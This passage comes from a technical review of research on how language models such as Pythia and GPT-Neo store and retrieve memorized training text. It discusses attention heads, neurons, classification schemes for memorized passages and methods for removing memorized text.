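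For Pythia-1.4B, classifiers trained on one kind of text and tested on another had an average AUC of 0.961, compared with 0.977 for new passages of the same kind. The 0.961 average excludes tests on chatbot conversations, where classifiers trained on other text reached only 0.765 to 0.849. Conversations were also the hardest text to predict for a classifier trained on them, with an AUC of 0.900. Transfer was weaker in the other two models, averaging 0.916 for Qwen and 0.876 for Llama.

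The classifier predicts what a model will store, not how the model will retrieve it, so this result does not show that the mechanism is shared. All the measurements come from the original model, before it has learned the passages. Text that is easy to fit will probably be memorized first, whichever heads later retrieve it. Similarly, one rule might predict which poems and which melodies a child will learn by heart, since short and often repeated ones are easier, but this would not show that the child recalls words and tunes in the same way.

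The classifier also transfers between models. When Borkar and colleagues trained it on one model and applied it to another, the average AUC was 0.924, compared with 0.964 when it was trained and tested on the same model. Pythia, Qwen and Llama have no heads in common, so successful transfer can't show that two domains use the same heads.

The passages are also memorized in different ways, which recur across domains. Borkar and colleagues sorted them into four groups by how well the original model already predicted them and how quickly it learned them from one training step. The first group was nearly memorized from the start. Compared with passages of similar initial difficulty, the model learned the second group faster, the third at about the usual rate and the fourth more slowly. All six sources had memorized passages in every group, but in different proportions. Pythia-1.4B learned 44%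 of its memorized code passages quickly and 9% slowly, compared with 28% and 21% of its memorized conversations. The boundaries between the groups are cut-offs on continuous scales, so the groups need not correspond to separate mechanisms, even for storing text.

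## Does memorization have dedicated parts of the network at all?

Researchers who look for memorization heads and circuits assume that some part of the network is specific to memorization. Some experiments support this by showing that disabling a few neurons, weights or heads can stop a model from reciting. Others suggest that a model recites with the same parts it uses to write anything else, and that only the stored content is specific to memorization. The evidence for dedicated storage is stronger than the evidence for dedicated retrieval, but the main experiments can't rule out a retrieval mechanism shared by all memorized text.

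### A head that attends to rare words

Some evidence for dedicated parts comes from a study of the small GPT-Neo by Stoehr and colleagues. They collected 442 passages that the model continued exactly for 50 tokens and 12,422 for which it got at most the first ten right. For 50 passages of each type, they computed how strongly the model's loss, or prediction error, depends on each weight (the gradient). The gradients were smaller overall for memorized passages, which the model already predicts well, but more concentrated in the lower layers. (The abstract and a figure caption disagree on this point, but totals by layer in the appendix support this reading.) The pattern changed smoothly as the number of matching tokens rose, with no obvious jump at full memorization.

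They then looked for weights that, when changed, would raise the loss on a memorized passage without affecting predictions on other passages. Head 2 in layer 1, which attends mainly to rare tokens, stood out. Retraining only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients made the model forget memorized passages at least as well as retraining all of them, and did less harm to other passages. Retraining a random 0.1% did not work.

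To measure how strongly attention heads favor rare tokens, Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens in each prompt by frequency and recorded how much each head attended to each rank. For head 2, the correlation between frequency and attention was −0.97. They suggest that the model may use a passage's rare words as a signature to look it up.

This doesn't show that the head is dedicated to memorization. They calculated the correlation over their whole collection, which contains far more non-memorized than memorized passages. The head evidently attends to rare words in ordinary text too. The retrained weights could also be anywhere in the network, and patching pointed to other components.

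Eichin and colleagues later disabled individual attention heads in Pythia models. In the model with 1 billion weights, zeroing one head in the first layer left only 6 of 64 memorized passages extractable and raised the loss on non-memorized passages by about 0.25. In models with 1.4 billion or more weights, no head they tried had this effect. They suggest that larger models contain several copies of the mechanism, though they searched only three attention layers per model.

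A rise of 0.25 in loss means a 28% rise in perplexity, so the head also matters for ordinary text. The exact-match test magnifies the effect on memorized text because, if errors were independent, a model that got 93% of tokens right would reproduce only about 10% of 32-token continuations exactly. As with the heads that Chen and colleagues ranked, a fair comparison would need equally predictable text that the model had not memorized.

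Eichin and colleagues also found that zeroing as few as 0.002% of Pythia-1B's weights outside the embeddings stopped it from reciting any of the 64 passages. The smaller interventions raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1. But they had chosen these weights for their influence on the same 64 passages. The weights may therefore store only those passages, and the result doesn't show that zeroing these weights would affect other memorized passages.

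### Neurons for a single passage

Researchers can separate these possibilities better by looking for the neurons behind one passage, because they can then test whether those neurons also affect other passages. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) first created cases with a known answer by training models to memorize new sentences while updating only the weights of a small random set of MLP neurons. When that set was 0.1% of the neurons in Pythia-6.9B, the best search method ranked 82% of them in the top 0.5% of neurons. Such methods can find concentrated storage where it exists, but this doesn't show that ordinary training concentrates memorized text in a few neurons.

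Chang and colleagues studied passages that the models had memorized in ordinary training, counting a passage as memorized if the model reproduced it almost word for word. They switched off the neurons that each method had picked for one passage, then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly in that passage and in other memorized passages.

| Neurons switched off in Pythia-6.9B | Accuracy on the target passage | Accuracy on other memorized passages | Change in perplexity on random text |
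|---|---|---|---|
| Best method, 0.1% | −29.2 points | −3.8 points | 0.16 |
| Best method, 0.5% | −57.7 points | −14.7 points | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients, 0.5% | −32.3 points | −4.9 points | 0.37 |
| Random, 0.5% | −0.2 points | −0.2 points | 0.02 |

Switching off 0.5% of neurons reduced accuracy on the target passage about four times as much as on the others. Any theory would predict some difference, since each passage has its own stored content. But the neurons are far from exclusive to the target passage. Switching off five times as many doubled the damage to the target and almost quadrupled the damage to other passages.

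Switching off the neurons for one passage was especially likely to disrupt related passages. In GPT-2 XL, doing this for one mailing address also disrupted other addresses, and there was similar interference among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related texts.

Chang and colleagues also compared switching off neurons throughout GPT-2 XL with switching off the same number in a single layer. Switching off neurons throughout the model usually erased more of the target passage. The exception was the lowest layer, where switching off neurons damaged memorized passages in general. They suggest that this layer does basic processing that all text needs, which could also explain why a first-layer head had such a large effect in Pythia-1B.

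### Two models that differ by one set of passages

None of these experiments shows what the same model would do if it had never seen a passage. Huang, Yang and Potts approximated this in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* by training two versions of Pythia from the same checkpoint. The control model continued on the original data, while the treatment model continued on the same data with new passages replacing some of it at regular intervals. These passages came from texts published after the Pile, and the researchers checked that they had little overlap with it.

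Experiments with this method, called sequence injection, showed that models memorize better when they already predict text well. With the same number of exposures, later checkpoints memorized longer stretches than earlier ones. They also usually memorized normal passages better than versions with the tokens shuffled. Shuffling preserves the rare words, so a signature of rare words can't be the whole explanation. But shuffled text is less predictable and gives the model more to store.

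Even when a model seems to have memorized a passage after a single exposure, its ability to reproduce the passage may depend heavily on ordinary prediction. Huang and colleagues examined such cases in Pythia-6.9B and found that 54% were templates whose variable parts usually appeared in the prompt. Most of the rest were variants of more common texts, or number sequences and other repeating patterns. When the researchers inserted a passage into the training data only once, the model reproduced at most about 12 tokens of it on average, with a batch size of 128, which is much smaller than the one used in Pythia's original training.

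### Which tokens depend on the prompt

Huang and colleagues next asked how much of a recitation depends on the prompt that triggers it. They patched in activations from random text at one prompt token and one layer, then checked whether the model still predicted the next memorized token. They did this for every prompt position and layer. The resulting score is

dependence = 1 − (share of replacements that leave the prediction intact, at the most sensitive location)

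For example, if the prediction survives 30% of replacements at the most sensitive location, its dependence is 0.7. (The published formula uses the least sensitive location, but this must be a slip, since the first token would then not always score 1, as the paper says it does.)

Fewer tokens depended on the prompt as the model recited more of the passage. Many depended instead on nearby structure. For example, a closing parenthesis depended on the opening one, and an object depended on its verb. Huang and colleagues concluded that a model may store information about only some of a passage's tokens and fill in the rest by ordinary language modelling.

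The test does not prove this, because the text already recited can act as a new prompt. A later token could then come from memory without depending on the original prompt, just as a singer may need the title to begin a song but remember each later line from the one before. Replacing one position at a time can also miss cases where several prompt tokens carry the same information.

The control model gives a more direct estimate. It correctly predicted about 25% of the memorized tokens without having seen the passages, so the treatment model must have learned something from the passages to predict the other 75%.

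### Transplanting activations

Huang and colleagues tested where that learning had its effect by copying activations from the treatment model into the control model while both read the same prompt. Copying the final layer's residual stream made the control model produce the next memorized token 85% of the time, which shows that the two models' activations are largely compatible. Copying a single layer's activations could produce one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four.

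They took this as evidence that no single place holds a whole passage. However, the control model never learned the rest of the passage, so it could also fail if the treatment model stores the passage in one place and looks it up one token at a time.

Another transplant tested whether the control model's own layers could do the same work. Huang and colleagues gave a layer in the control model the input that the corresponding layer receives in the treatment model. They compared the result with copying that layer's output directly:

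reuse = (success with copied input − baseline) / (success with copied output − baseline)

The baseline is the success rate when they copied the surrounding activations but the layer still received the control model's input. If the baseline were 10%, and success were 40% after copying the input and 60% after copying the output, reuse would be (40 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.6. In a Pythia model with 160 million weights, reuse was above 0.5 for most attention and MLP layers. These layers could help recite a passage they had not been trained on if earlier layers supplied the right input.

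Reuse was only about 0.3 in MLP layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4. Huang and colleagues think these layers probably store some of the memorized information. They argue against dedicated mechanisms, but their results point to the same part of the network as those of Stoehr and colleagues. Using a different method, Eichin and colleagues later found that much of the learning that produces memorization also happens in the lower layers of Pythia.

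The experiment that best separates storage from retrieval is by Huang and colleagues, who froze parts of the model during training. When they trained only the MLP weights and showed each passage once every 10,000 examples, the model memorized about 40 tokens, 80% as many as when they trained all the weights. They concluded that memorization requires changes to the MLP layers but can largely rely on existing attention patterns. When each passage appeared only once every 50,000 examples, training either the MLP layers or the attention heads alone was not enough.

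This helps explain why other studies differ on where memorization happens. An MLP layer could store the content and an attention head could help retrieve it, so disabling either would stop the recitation. Chang and colleagues studied only MLP neurons, and *Guess or Recall?* (2025), a later study of Pythia, covers only attention weights, so neither approach can show how MLP layers and attention work together.

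### Removal that leaves the passage behind

If a few components of a model were dedicated to a passage, removing them should delete it. Huang and colleagues tested this on the small GPT-Neo, using removal methods from Stoehr and colleagues and from Chang and colleagues. After removal, they tried about 1,000 altered prompts per passage. Some started or ended at a different point, and others had a word replaced by a similar one. The table gives the average length of the longest match between the model's output and the original 50-token continuation.

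| Removal method | Original prompt | Different start or end | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training all weights to forget | 19 tokens | 35 tokens | 31 tokens |
| Training 0.1% of weights to forget | 23 tokens | 36 tokens | 34 tokens |
| Switching off neurons | 4 tokens | 14 tokens | 11 tokens |

For the two training methods, the researchers could recover 22% of passages in full with the original prompt and 56% with altered ones. Taking the best of so many prompts overstates how easily a typical prompt would recover a passage. But even one success shows that the weights still hold most of what is needed to recite it. Switching off neurons worked better, though the model then often produced repetitive text.

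Huang and colleagues concluded that removing memorized text without harming the model will be very difficult. Later results on Pythia by Eichin and colleagues are more encouraging, since zeroing a tiny share of the weights stopped recitation with little effect on other text. However, they tested only the original prompts, so the passages may still be recoverable.

### Early candidates and late confidence

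Work on idioms suggests how a stored phrase becomes an output. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 English idioms whose endings are hard to guess without knowing the phrase. For example, many liquids could follow "crying over spilt", but the idiom requires "milk". They tested two sizes each of GPT-2 and BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They applied each model's final output step to every layer to see which word scored highest at that layer.

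When a model completed an idiom correctly, it did so in two steps. In the early layers, the right word rose from thousands of places down the ranking to near the top, but its probability stayed low. In the later layers, its probability rose sharply, to above 60% on average. For ordinary Wikipedia text and idioms that the model got wrong, the two steps were less distinct and the final probability was only about 20%.

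Haviv and colleagues checked this by zeroing most of the MLP output in groups of up to three neighbouring layers of GPT-2 medium. Zeroing it in the lowest layers often changed the predicted word, but this effect fell steeply over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, zeroing rarely changed the word and mainly lowered the model's confidence. They found the same two steps when GPT-2 medium completed facts.

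Stoehr and colleagues cite this as support for their own findings about the lower layers, and the later results on Pythia fit it too. But completing an idiom takes only one word from memory, whereas a recitation continues for dozens of tokens. The comparison also doesn't separate memory from confidence, because a model may go through the same two steps whenever only one answer is plausible, such as a closing bracket or the next number in a sequence. Comparing idioms with equally confident predictions of that kind would show whether the pattern is specific to memory.

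### What a model contains and what it expresses

The intermediate layers can also contain information that the model's output step does not yet pick up. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measured these separately. They studied membership signals, which are signs that a text was in the training data, whether or not the model can recite it. For each layer, they calculated

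- decodable information = baseline loss − loss of a simple classifier trained on the layer's activations
- used information = baseline loss − loss when the model's own output step reads the layer

The baseline predicts each token only from how common it is. If the baseline's loss is 8, the classifier's is 5 and the output step's is 6, then the layer has 3 units of decodable information (8 − 5) and 2 of used information (8 − 6). The classifier is linear, so it can miss information that is not encoded linearly.

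Dai and colleagues measured how further training changed these scores for texts the model had trained on and for similar texts it had not. Ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics problems increased both used and decodable information more for the training texts, and the difference grew with repeated exposure. They also tested a method for detecting training data that rewards a model for reconstructing candidate texts. This method reduced used information for both groups, but less for the training texts. In one version, the difference in used information at the final layer was 0.18 on one set of problems and 0.20 on another, with no comparable difference in decodable information.

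So training can change how strongly a model expresses information about a text without a matching change in how much of that information its activations contain. This makes it more plausible that access is separate from storage, as in Lasy and colleagues' trigger hypothesis, although Dai and colleagues did not study recitation.

Their results also show how a general change can look specific to memorization. A single direction accounted for 78% to 95% of the variation in how the reward-based method changed the activations, and that direction was largely the same for both groups of texts. A head could likewise do the same job in memorized and unmemorized text but affect them to different degrees.

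### If the shared mechanism is ordinary prediction

If every recitation relies on ordinary language modelling, it is hard to tell whether memorization has one shared mechanism or no dedicated mechanism. Both hypotheses can explain why the same heads matter for many passages. The difference is whether those heads do anything for memorized text that they don't do for equally predictable non-memorized text. The studies of single heads and neurons did not make that comparison.

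Sequence injection doesn't answer the question either, because the control model had already memorized other passages. In the transplant experiments, it had trained on the Pile for 80,000 steps before the researchers introduced the new text. Eichin and colleagues' results suggest that a shared memorization mechanism forms in a first-layer head within the first 10,000 steps. The frozen attention heads that helped retrieve new passages could therefore have been ordinary language-modelling heads or part of an existing mechanism for memorized text. Either could also explain why later checkpoints memorize better.

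A stricter experiment would start with a model trained on text with as little repetition as possible, so that it had memorized almost nothing. Researchers could then freeze its attention heads and inject new passages. If it memorized them as well as a normally trained model, existing language skills would be enough for retrieval. If it did much worse despite predicting new text equally well, the normal model would probably have developed something extra for retrieval.

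Even if memorization has no dedicated mechanism, a model may use different parts of its network to recite a source file than to recite an email, just as it may when writing new code and new email. The parts could also change from token to token, since Huang and colleagues suggest that a model may reconstruct different tokens of the same passage in different ways.

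## Do the kinds of memorization follow domains or cut across them?

Researchers have sorted memorized passages by source, such as "GitHub" or "Enron email", but also by how often they occur in the training data and by how much of the continuation the model could work out from the prompt. The kinds defined by frequency or predictability occur in both code and prose. If code contains more of one kind and email more of another, a difference between kinds can look like a difference between domains.

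Small samples provide fairly good evidence that models learn rare and common passages differently. The evidence that they retrieve different kinds of passages differently is weaker.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) proposed three classes of memorization modelled on human memory. People recite what they have seen many times, reconstruct a passage from its general pattern, and occasionally recollect something they saw only once. The researchers applied these classes to a published list of passages where Pythia models, given a 32-token prompt, reproduce the next 32 tokens exactly.

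| Class | Rule | Example | Share of Pythia-12B's memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recitation | The continuation occurs more than five times in the training data | A Bible verse with 175 copies | 83.7% |
| Reconstruction | Five copies or fewer, and the text repeats or counts upwards | "181 182 183 184 …" | 2.9% |
| Recollection | Five copies or fewer, and no such template | A legal list of factors in child custody, with two copies | 13.3% |

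The shares in the table are calculated from the published counts. The published percentages for this model (84.56, 4.10 and 11.34) don't match those counts. By the counts, reconstruction's share was 3.0% at 86% of training and 2.9% at the end. The sudden rise in reconstruction that Prashanth and colleagues describe near the end of training is therefore a result of the error in the percentages, and not, as they suggest, of the model having learned to handle more complex templates. Recollection's share does grow with model size, from 4.5% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest.

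Recollection includes every passage that the other two rules don't cover, and the template rule is narrow, so some predictable passages are classed as recollection. One such code passage defines a function called mode_custom_5 that returns item 5 of a list, then a function called mode_custom_6 that returns item 6, a pattern a reader could continue without having seen the passage.

Many of the prose examples are legal or religious texts, which are likely to be common. Prashanth and colleagues suggest that the model has memorized small differences between versions, such as two translations of the same verse. A passage with four exact copies may therefore also have many near-copies, which the count does not include.

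### Different predictors for different classes

Prashanth and colleagues argue that a classification is useful if the factors that predict memorization work differently in each class. They trained one statistical model to predict which passages Pythia memorizes, then trained a separate one for each class. The separate models were more accurate overall than the single model, and more accurate than models based on the best three-way split that an automatic search found. They did worse on recollection, where many of the passages they flagged as memorized were not.

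Some factors did affect the kinds of memorization differently. Additional copies made memorization more likely for passages with five copies or fewer, but made little difference beyond five. Rare words made a passage with few copies less likely to be memorized. Except in templates, unpredictable prompts made memorization more likely, perhaps because an unusual prompt leads to only one continuation, while a predictable one may start a common pattern.

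This does not establish three mechanisms. Suppose the chance of memorization rises from 1% at one copy to 40% at six copies and then levels off. A single smooth curve describes all the text, but a researcher who fits separate lines below and above six copies will find that copies matter in one class and not in the other. The predictors also concern which passages the model stores, and researchers can infer little from them about how it retrieves those passages.

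All three classes include both code and prose, so they cut across this broad division between domains. Within every class, though, Pythia memorized a larger share of the code than of the prose.

### Attention patterns as pictures

If models retrieve these classes differently, their internal activity should differ between classes. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier looked for such differences by treating attention as a set of images. At each token, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, so the weights for a 64-token passage fill a triangle in a 64-by-64 grid. If the passage repeats a phrase from 20 tokens earlier, each repeated token may attend to the position 20 columns back, which produces a diagonal line in the grid.

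The researchers trained convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a type of image classifier that can recognize a pattern wherever it appears in a picture. They tested each way of classifying passages as follows:

1. Merge the heads in each layer into one grid, using either the highest or the average weight at each position. This reduces Pythia-12B's 1,440 heads to 36 grids.
2. Draw 4,000 training passages and 2,000 test passages from each class, including a class of non-memorized text.
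3. Train eight versions of the classifier on each of three sizes of Pythia, and test them after each of three passes through the data. This gives 144,000 test predictions per class.
4. Score each class, and rank the classification by its worst class.

The score is F1, which combines two proportions:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of passages assigned to a class that really belong there, and R is the share of the class that the classifier finds. The classifier labelled 153,012 test passages as recollection, and 96,014 of those labels were correct, so P is 63%. There were 144,000 recollected passages, so R is 67%. These give an F1 of 64.7%. The taxonomy of recitation, reconstruction and recollection gets the score of its worst class, which was recollection, so its score is also 64.7%.

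Dentan and colleagues compared 54 classifications built from yes-or-no questions about the number of copies, whether the passage was a template, whether it was source code, and how much the continuation overlapped with the prompt. They measured overlap with two ROUGE scores, one based on the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order and the other on shared runs of three words.

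The best classification had only two classes of memorized text, guess and recall. A passage is a guess if it is a template or either ROUGE score is at least 0.5, and otherwise it is recall. One guess is a list of software libraries in which each entry repeats most of the previous one. The older taxonomy classifies it as recollection because it has five copies. One example of recall is a news passage about the Germanwings air crash, which has 783 copies.

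The table shows some of the results. The last column puts classifications with three and four classes on a common scale, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect.

| Classes besides non-memorized text | F1 of the worst class | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Guess; all other memorized text | 89.0% | 84% |
| Template; all other memorized text | 87.7% | 82% |
| More than five copies; all other memorized text | 80.8% | 71% |
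| Code; all other memorized text | 75.6% | 63% |
| 50 copies or fewer; code; the rest | 72.8% | 64% |
| Guess; more than five copies; the rest | 69.1% | 59% |
| Recitation; reconstruction; recollection | 64.7% | 53% |

### Code compared with guessing

The attention patterns for memorized text follow predictability from the prompt more closely than the boundary between code and other text. Dividing the text into guesses and recall gave a worst-class score of 89.0%, while dividing it into code and everything else gave 75.6%.

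They follow that boundary to some extent, since 75.6% is far above chance. But the difference the classifier detects need not come from memorization. Code has its own punctuation and line breaks, and Dentan and colleagues point out that line breaks attract strong attention and show up as vertical bars in the grid. A classifier could probably use these features to recognize code that the model hasn't memorized. The benchmark also did not compare email with web pages or Wikipedia, so it tests only one boundary between domains.

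The best classification with four classes includes code and has a worst-class score of 72.8%, but this is weak support for a separate code mechanism. The classification first sets aside all passages with 50 copies or fewer, so its code class contains only heavily copied code. Its lead also depends on the model size and the metric. In the extended version of *Guess or Recall?*, a classification that uses guesses instead of code scores slightly higher on Pythia-6.9B, at 71.5% against 70.8%. Replacing code with templates lowers the worst-class score to 68.3% but raises the average across classes from 77.9% to 81.6%.

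### Guessing in lower layers, recall in upper layers

Dentan and colleagues next asked which parts of the attention grids the classifiers relied on. For each passage, they traced the classifier's decision back to the positions that supported the correct class and subtracted the average support for the other classes. They then multiplied the result by the attention weights and averaged these products over many passages.

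In Pythia-12B, the evidence for guessing peaked in layer 6 of 36, as diagonal lines of attention linking tokens to matching places in the prompt. The evidence for recall peaked in the last layer, just below the main diagonal, where each token attends to the few tokens immediately before it. Non-memorized text stood out most in the middle layers.

This could explain some disagreements about where memorization happens. Dentan and colleagues found that 54% of the samples used by Stoehr and colleagues were code. They suggest that the lower-layer activity in that study came largely from guessing. If so, the study's result may not apply to memorized text in general.

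It could also explain apparent differences between domains. If memorized code consists mostly of guesses and memorized prose mostly of recall, a circuit found in one will transfer poorly to the other, even if both use the same two mechanisms. Memorized code could plausibly be mostly guesses because code often repeats names and whole lines. But some memorized text in source files is licence notices, which the model may have to recall.

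Lasy and colleagues' results don't clearly fit this explanation. Their 141-edge Wikipedia circuit worked somewhat better on GitHub code than on email or web pages. If code were mostly guesses and Wikipedia mostly recall, the circuit should have worked worst on code. The Wikipedia passages may have been unusually predictable, since the published examples are formulaic biographies of sportspeople. Counting guesses and recall in each of the four samples would help settle this.

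### What the classifiers may have detected

The benchmark's main weakness is that the classifiers may be detecting repetition in the text. It defines a guess as a template or a passage whose continuation overlaps heavily with its prompt, and overlapping text tends to produce the diagonal lines in attention that the classifiers detect, whether or not the model has memorized it.

Non-memorized passages with equally high overlap would provide a control. If the classifiers confused them with guesses, the diagonal lines would reflect only the layout of the text; if not, the model would be doing something different with the memorized passages. Dentan and colleagues' comparison with non-memorized text can't settle this, because they did not match the passages for overlap.

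The 0.5 cut-off makes little difference. When the researchers raised both ROUGE thresholds to 0.9, the worst-class score stayed above 88%, and the template rule alone gave 87.7%. Most of the success therefore seems to come from recognizing obvious templates. That is consistent with a real distinction, but it is weaker evidence about passages that are only partly predictable.

The definition also covers only predictability from the prompt. A model might guess the end of an athlete's biography because it has seen thousands of similar ones, even if the continuation shares few words with the prompt. The benchmark would count this as recall. Some of the "recall" activity in the last layers could therefore be ordinary prediction of familiar kinds of text.

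Confidence could be another signal the classifiers use. In Pythia-2.8B, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found that attention heads put more than 95% of their attention on a single token about 1.4 times as often for memorized passages as for others. They did not match the two groups of passages for predictability, so the sharper attention may reflect memorization or just text that is easy to predict.

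The layer results may also understate any step shared by guessing and recall, because the method subtracts the average support for the other two classes. A retrieval step that supported both equally, and non-memorized text not at all, would appear at only about half its strength. Chen and colleagues propose such a shared process, in which early layers prepare the memorized content and later layers turn it into an output. They found that the probability of the correct token rises slowly in early layers and sharply in later ones, but this also happens for non-memorized text, so it is only weak evidence of a memorization mechanism.

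Dentan and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is indirect, comes only from Pythia and leaves out the MLP layers. They did not disable the attention patterns to see whether guessing or recall would stop. A useful next step would be to train a classifier to separate guesses from recall in code alone, then test it on prose. If it worked equally well on prose, the distinction would cut across the two domains. Disabling the relevant layers and testing the model on guessed code, recalled code, guessed prose and recalled prose would show whether it depends on those layers in each case.

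### How the weights learn rare and common passages

Eichin and colleagues studied how Pythia learns memorized text, using 32 passages from each of four groups. The groups were recited text, recollected text, non-memorized text with more than five copies, and non-memorized text with five or fewer. The researchers excluded code and templates, so the sample probably lacked most of the text that the model could easily guess.

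They broke each change in a passage's loss into contributions from different parts of a training update:

change in loss = −(sensitivity) × (size of the update) × (alignment)

Sensitivity is how strongly the loss responds to changes in the weights. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the update and the direction that lowers the loss fastest. A value of 1 means they point the same way, 0 means the update has no effect on the model's prediction of the passage, and a negative value means the update makes the prediction worse. With a sensitivity of 2 and an update of size 0.05, an alignment of 0.35 lowers the loss by 0.035, while an alignment of −0.1 raises it by 0.01.

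The formula gives the exact effect of a known update, but Eichin and colleagues had to simulate the updates. At many saved checkpoints, they added their passages to a batch of other training text, left out the optimizer's momentum and estimated another part of its state. Their values therefore estimate how a passage would have changed the model at each checkpoint, which may differ from how it changed the model when it appeared in the actual training.

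The researchers first measured self-alignment, which is how much the update from a passage helps the model predict that same passage. For most of Pythia-1B's training, self-alignment was between 0.3 and 0.4 for recited text, about 0.25 for recollected text and about 0.18 for both control groups. The loss on recited text also fell below the controls' loss after about 256 training steps, compared with about 1,000 for recollected text.

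From about step 256, updates from other text increasingly worked against the recited passages but had almost no effect, on average, on recollected passages or controls. Eichin and colleagues conclude that a model has to keep seeing recited passages to avoid forgetting them, while it retains recollected passages because training on other text has little effect on them. The controls include text with many copies, so duplication alone does not seem to explain why other updates work against recited passages.

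The self-alignment values of 0.18, 0.25 and 0.35 could be points on a continuous scale, so they don't by themselves show that there are two classes. The conflict with other data is better evidence, but the researchers compared only two groups of memorized text, divided at five copies. Measuring passages with 2, 5, 10, 50 and 500 copies would show whether the conflict begins suddenly or grows gradually. The conflict also weakens in larger models, so the difference may matter less there.

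Both kinds of text were learned in mostly the same parts of the model. Self-alignment was highest in the lower layers and in the MLPs, and the conflict over recited text was concentrated in the lowest four layers. Because the sample excluded code and templates, this counts against the idea that lower layers matter mainly for guessing. The two studies may still be compatible, since one measures where training changes the model and the other measures which attention patterns distinguish the classes in the trained model.

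### Is rarely seen text a separate class?

The two studies appear to disagree about recollection. Dentan and colleagues found that the classifiers often confused recollected text with the other classes, and concluded that memorization after a few exposures is probably an illusion. Eichin and colleagues found that recollected text behaves differently from recited text throughout most of training.

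The studies disagree partly because their samples differ. Dentan and colleagues used recollected text that included many near-templates, and the classifiers labelled about 18% of it as reconstruction. Eichin and colleagues filtered out most such passages.

The benchmark also doesn't rule out that copies affect attention. When the classifiers had to separate guesses, passages with more than five copies, and the remaining memorized text, every class scored at least 69.1%. That is poor compared with 89.0% but well above the 25% expected by chance. The classifiers therefore detected some difference, though it may have been greater confidence on heavily copied text.

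Near-copies are another reason to doubt that recollected text is rare. Huang and colleagues showed that apparent memorization after one exposure often involves templates or variants of common text. Borkar and colleagues found a related effect in fine-tuning after excluding exact and near-duplicate passages. They compared memorized and non-memorized passages that were equally difficult for the original model and learned at a similar speed, and counted how often eight-token pieces of each continuation appeared elsewhere in the fine-tuning data.

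For quickly learned mathematics passages in Pythia-1.4B, the median total was about 4,700 for memorized text and 35 for non-memorized text. For slowly learned chatbot conversations, the totals were about 5,600 and 84. Email was an exception, probably because most messages share headers and disclaimers, but when the researchers counted 32-token pieces, memorized emails also had more overlap than non-memorized ones. So a passage that is rare as a whole can still be made of common parts.

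Borkar and colleagues also found that passages the model learned faster generally overlapped more with its earlier training data. In code, the median total overlap was 637 for passages learned quickly, 223 for those learned at a moderate speed and 114 for those learned slowly. This pattern held in most domains and looks more like a gradual effect of familiarity than separate kinds of memorization.

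These findings show that the number of exact copies is a poor measure of how often a model has effectively seen a passage. The difference in training that Eichin and colleagues found may be real, but it could be between text repeated exactly and text repeated with small variations, rather than between common and rare text. Sorting their passages by the number of near-copies as well as exact copies would test this.

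### Learned differently, retrieved in the same way

A model could learn recited and recollected text differently and still retrieve both through the same mechanism. Training determines which weights change and how well the changes last, while retrieval depends on how the trained model processes a prompt.

Results from Pythia-1B fit this possibility. When Eichin and colleagues disabled the first-layer head discussed earlier, only 5 of the 32 recited passages and 1 of the 32 recollected passages remained extractable, so extraction in both groups depends on that head. But the model also depends on it for ordinary text, and the researchers found no such head in larger models.

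The few individual weights whose removal stopped recitation were mostly in attention layers, although self-alignment had been strongest in the MLPs. This would make sense if attention helps retrieve both kinds of passage from content stored in the MLPs. But the researchers chose the weights using both kinds together, so the set could include some weights needed only for recited text and others needed only for recollected text.

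It would be more informative to choose the weights using only recited passages and test them on recollected passages, especially if the researchers then did the reverse. If changing either set of weights stopped the model from reproducing both kinds of passage, with little harm to equally predictable non-memorized text, the two kinds would probably share a retrieval mechanism. If each set affected only its own kind, separate retrieval would be more likely, although differences in stored content could also produce that result. Repeating the test with several samples of each kind would show how much the results depend on the passages chosen.

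## Does a remedy found on one kind of text work on another?

Some methods for suppressing memorization also work on text that researchers didn't use to design them, while others work only on the passages used to fit them. If a remedy for memorized code also stopped a model from reciting email, without harming its other abilities, memorized code and email would probably share part of a mechanism. So far no remedy has clearly done both. Those that work on the widest range of text also damage other abilities, and researchers have rarely fitted a remedy on one domain and tested it on another.

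### How a broad remedy can mislead

Suppose a model recites code with one mechanism and email with another, and both need an early layer that identifies the words in the prompt. If a researcher trying to stop the model from reciting code disables that layer, the model also stops reciting email. The remedy works on both kinds of text, even though the two mechanisms share only a layer that the model needs for all text.

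The control is text that the model has not memorized but that comes from the same domains and is equally predictable. The rankings of attention heads lacked this control. If the remedy harms performance only on the memorized text, it affects something specific to memorization.

A remedy that stops a model from reciting both code and email might still have disabled two separate memorization mechanisms. To find out, researchers could reduce the remedy to the changes needed to stop the model from reciting code, then test this smaller version on email. If it no longer worked there, the original remedy probably disabled two mechanisms.

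A failure to transfer is also ambiguous, because a remedy that erases the stored content of particular passages will fail on all others, including those from the same domain. Researchers therefore have to test the remedy on other memorized passages from the original domain before they can attribute the failure to the change of domain.

### Switching off attention in the upper layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, used a remedy that they had not fitted to any text. They made every attention head in one layer attend only to the current token, so the layer could no longer bring in information from earlier tokens. They tested this on two GPT-Neo and four Pythia models, using 15,000 heavily memorized passages from the Pile for each family.

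Menta and colleagues switched off attention in one layer at a time. In the upper quarter of the layers, this sharply reduced exact recitation and had little effect on benchmarks of reading and reasoning. In the lower layers, it also stopped recitation, but benchmark scores fell to chance and the text became incoherent. Larger models were harder to disrupt. When the researchers switched off attention in a whole quarter of the layers, exact recitation fell to nearly zero whichever quarter they chose, and the upper quarter again did the least harm to benchmark scores.

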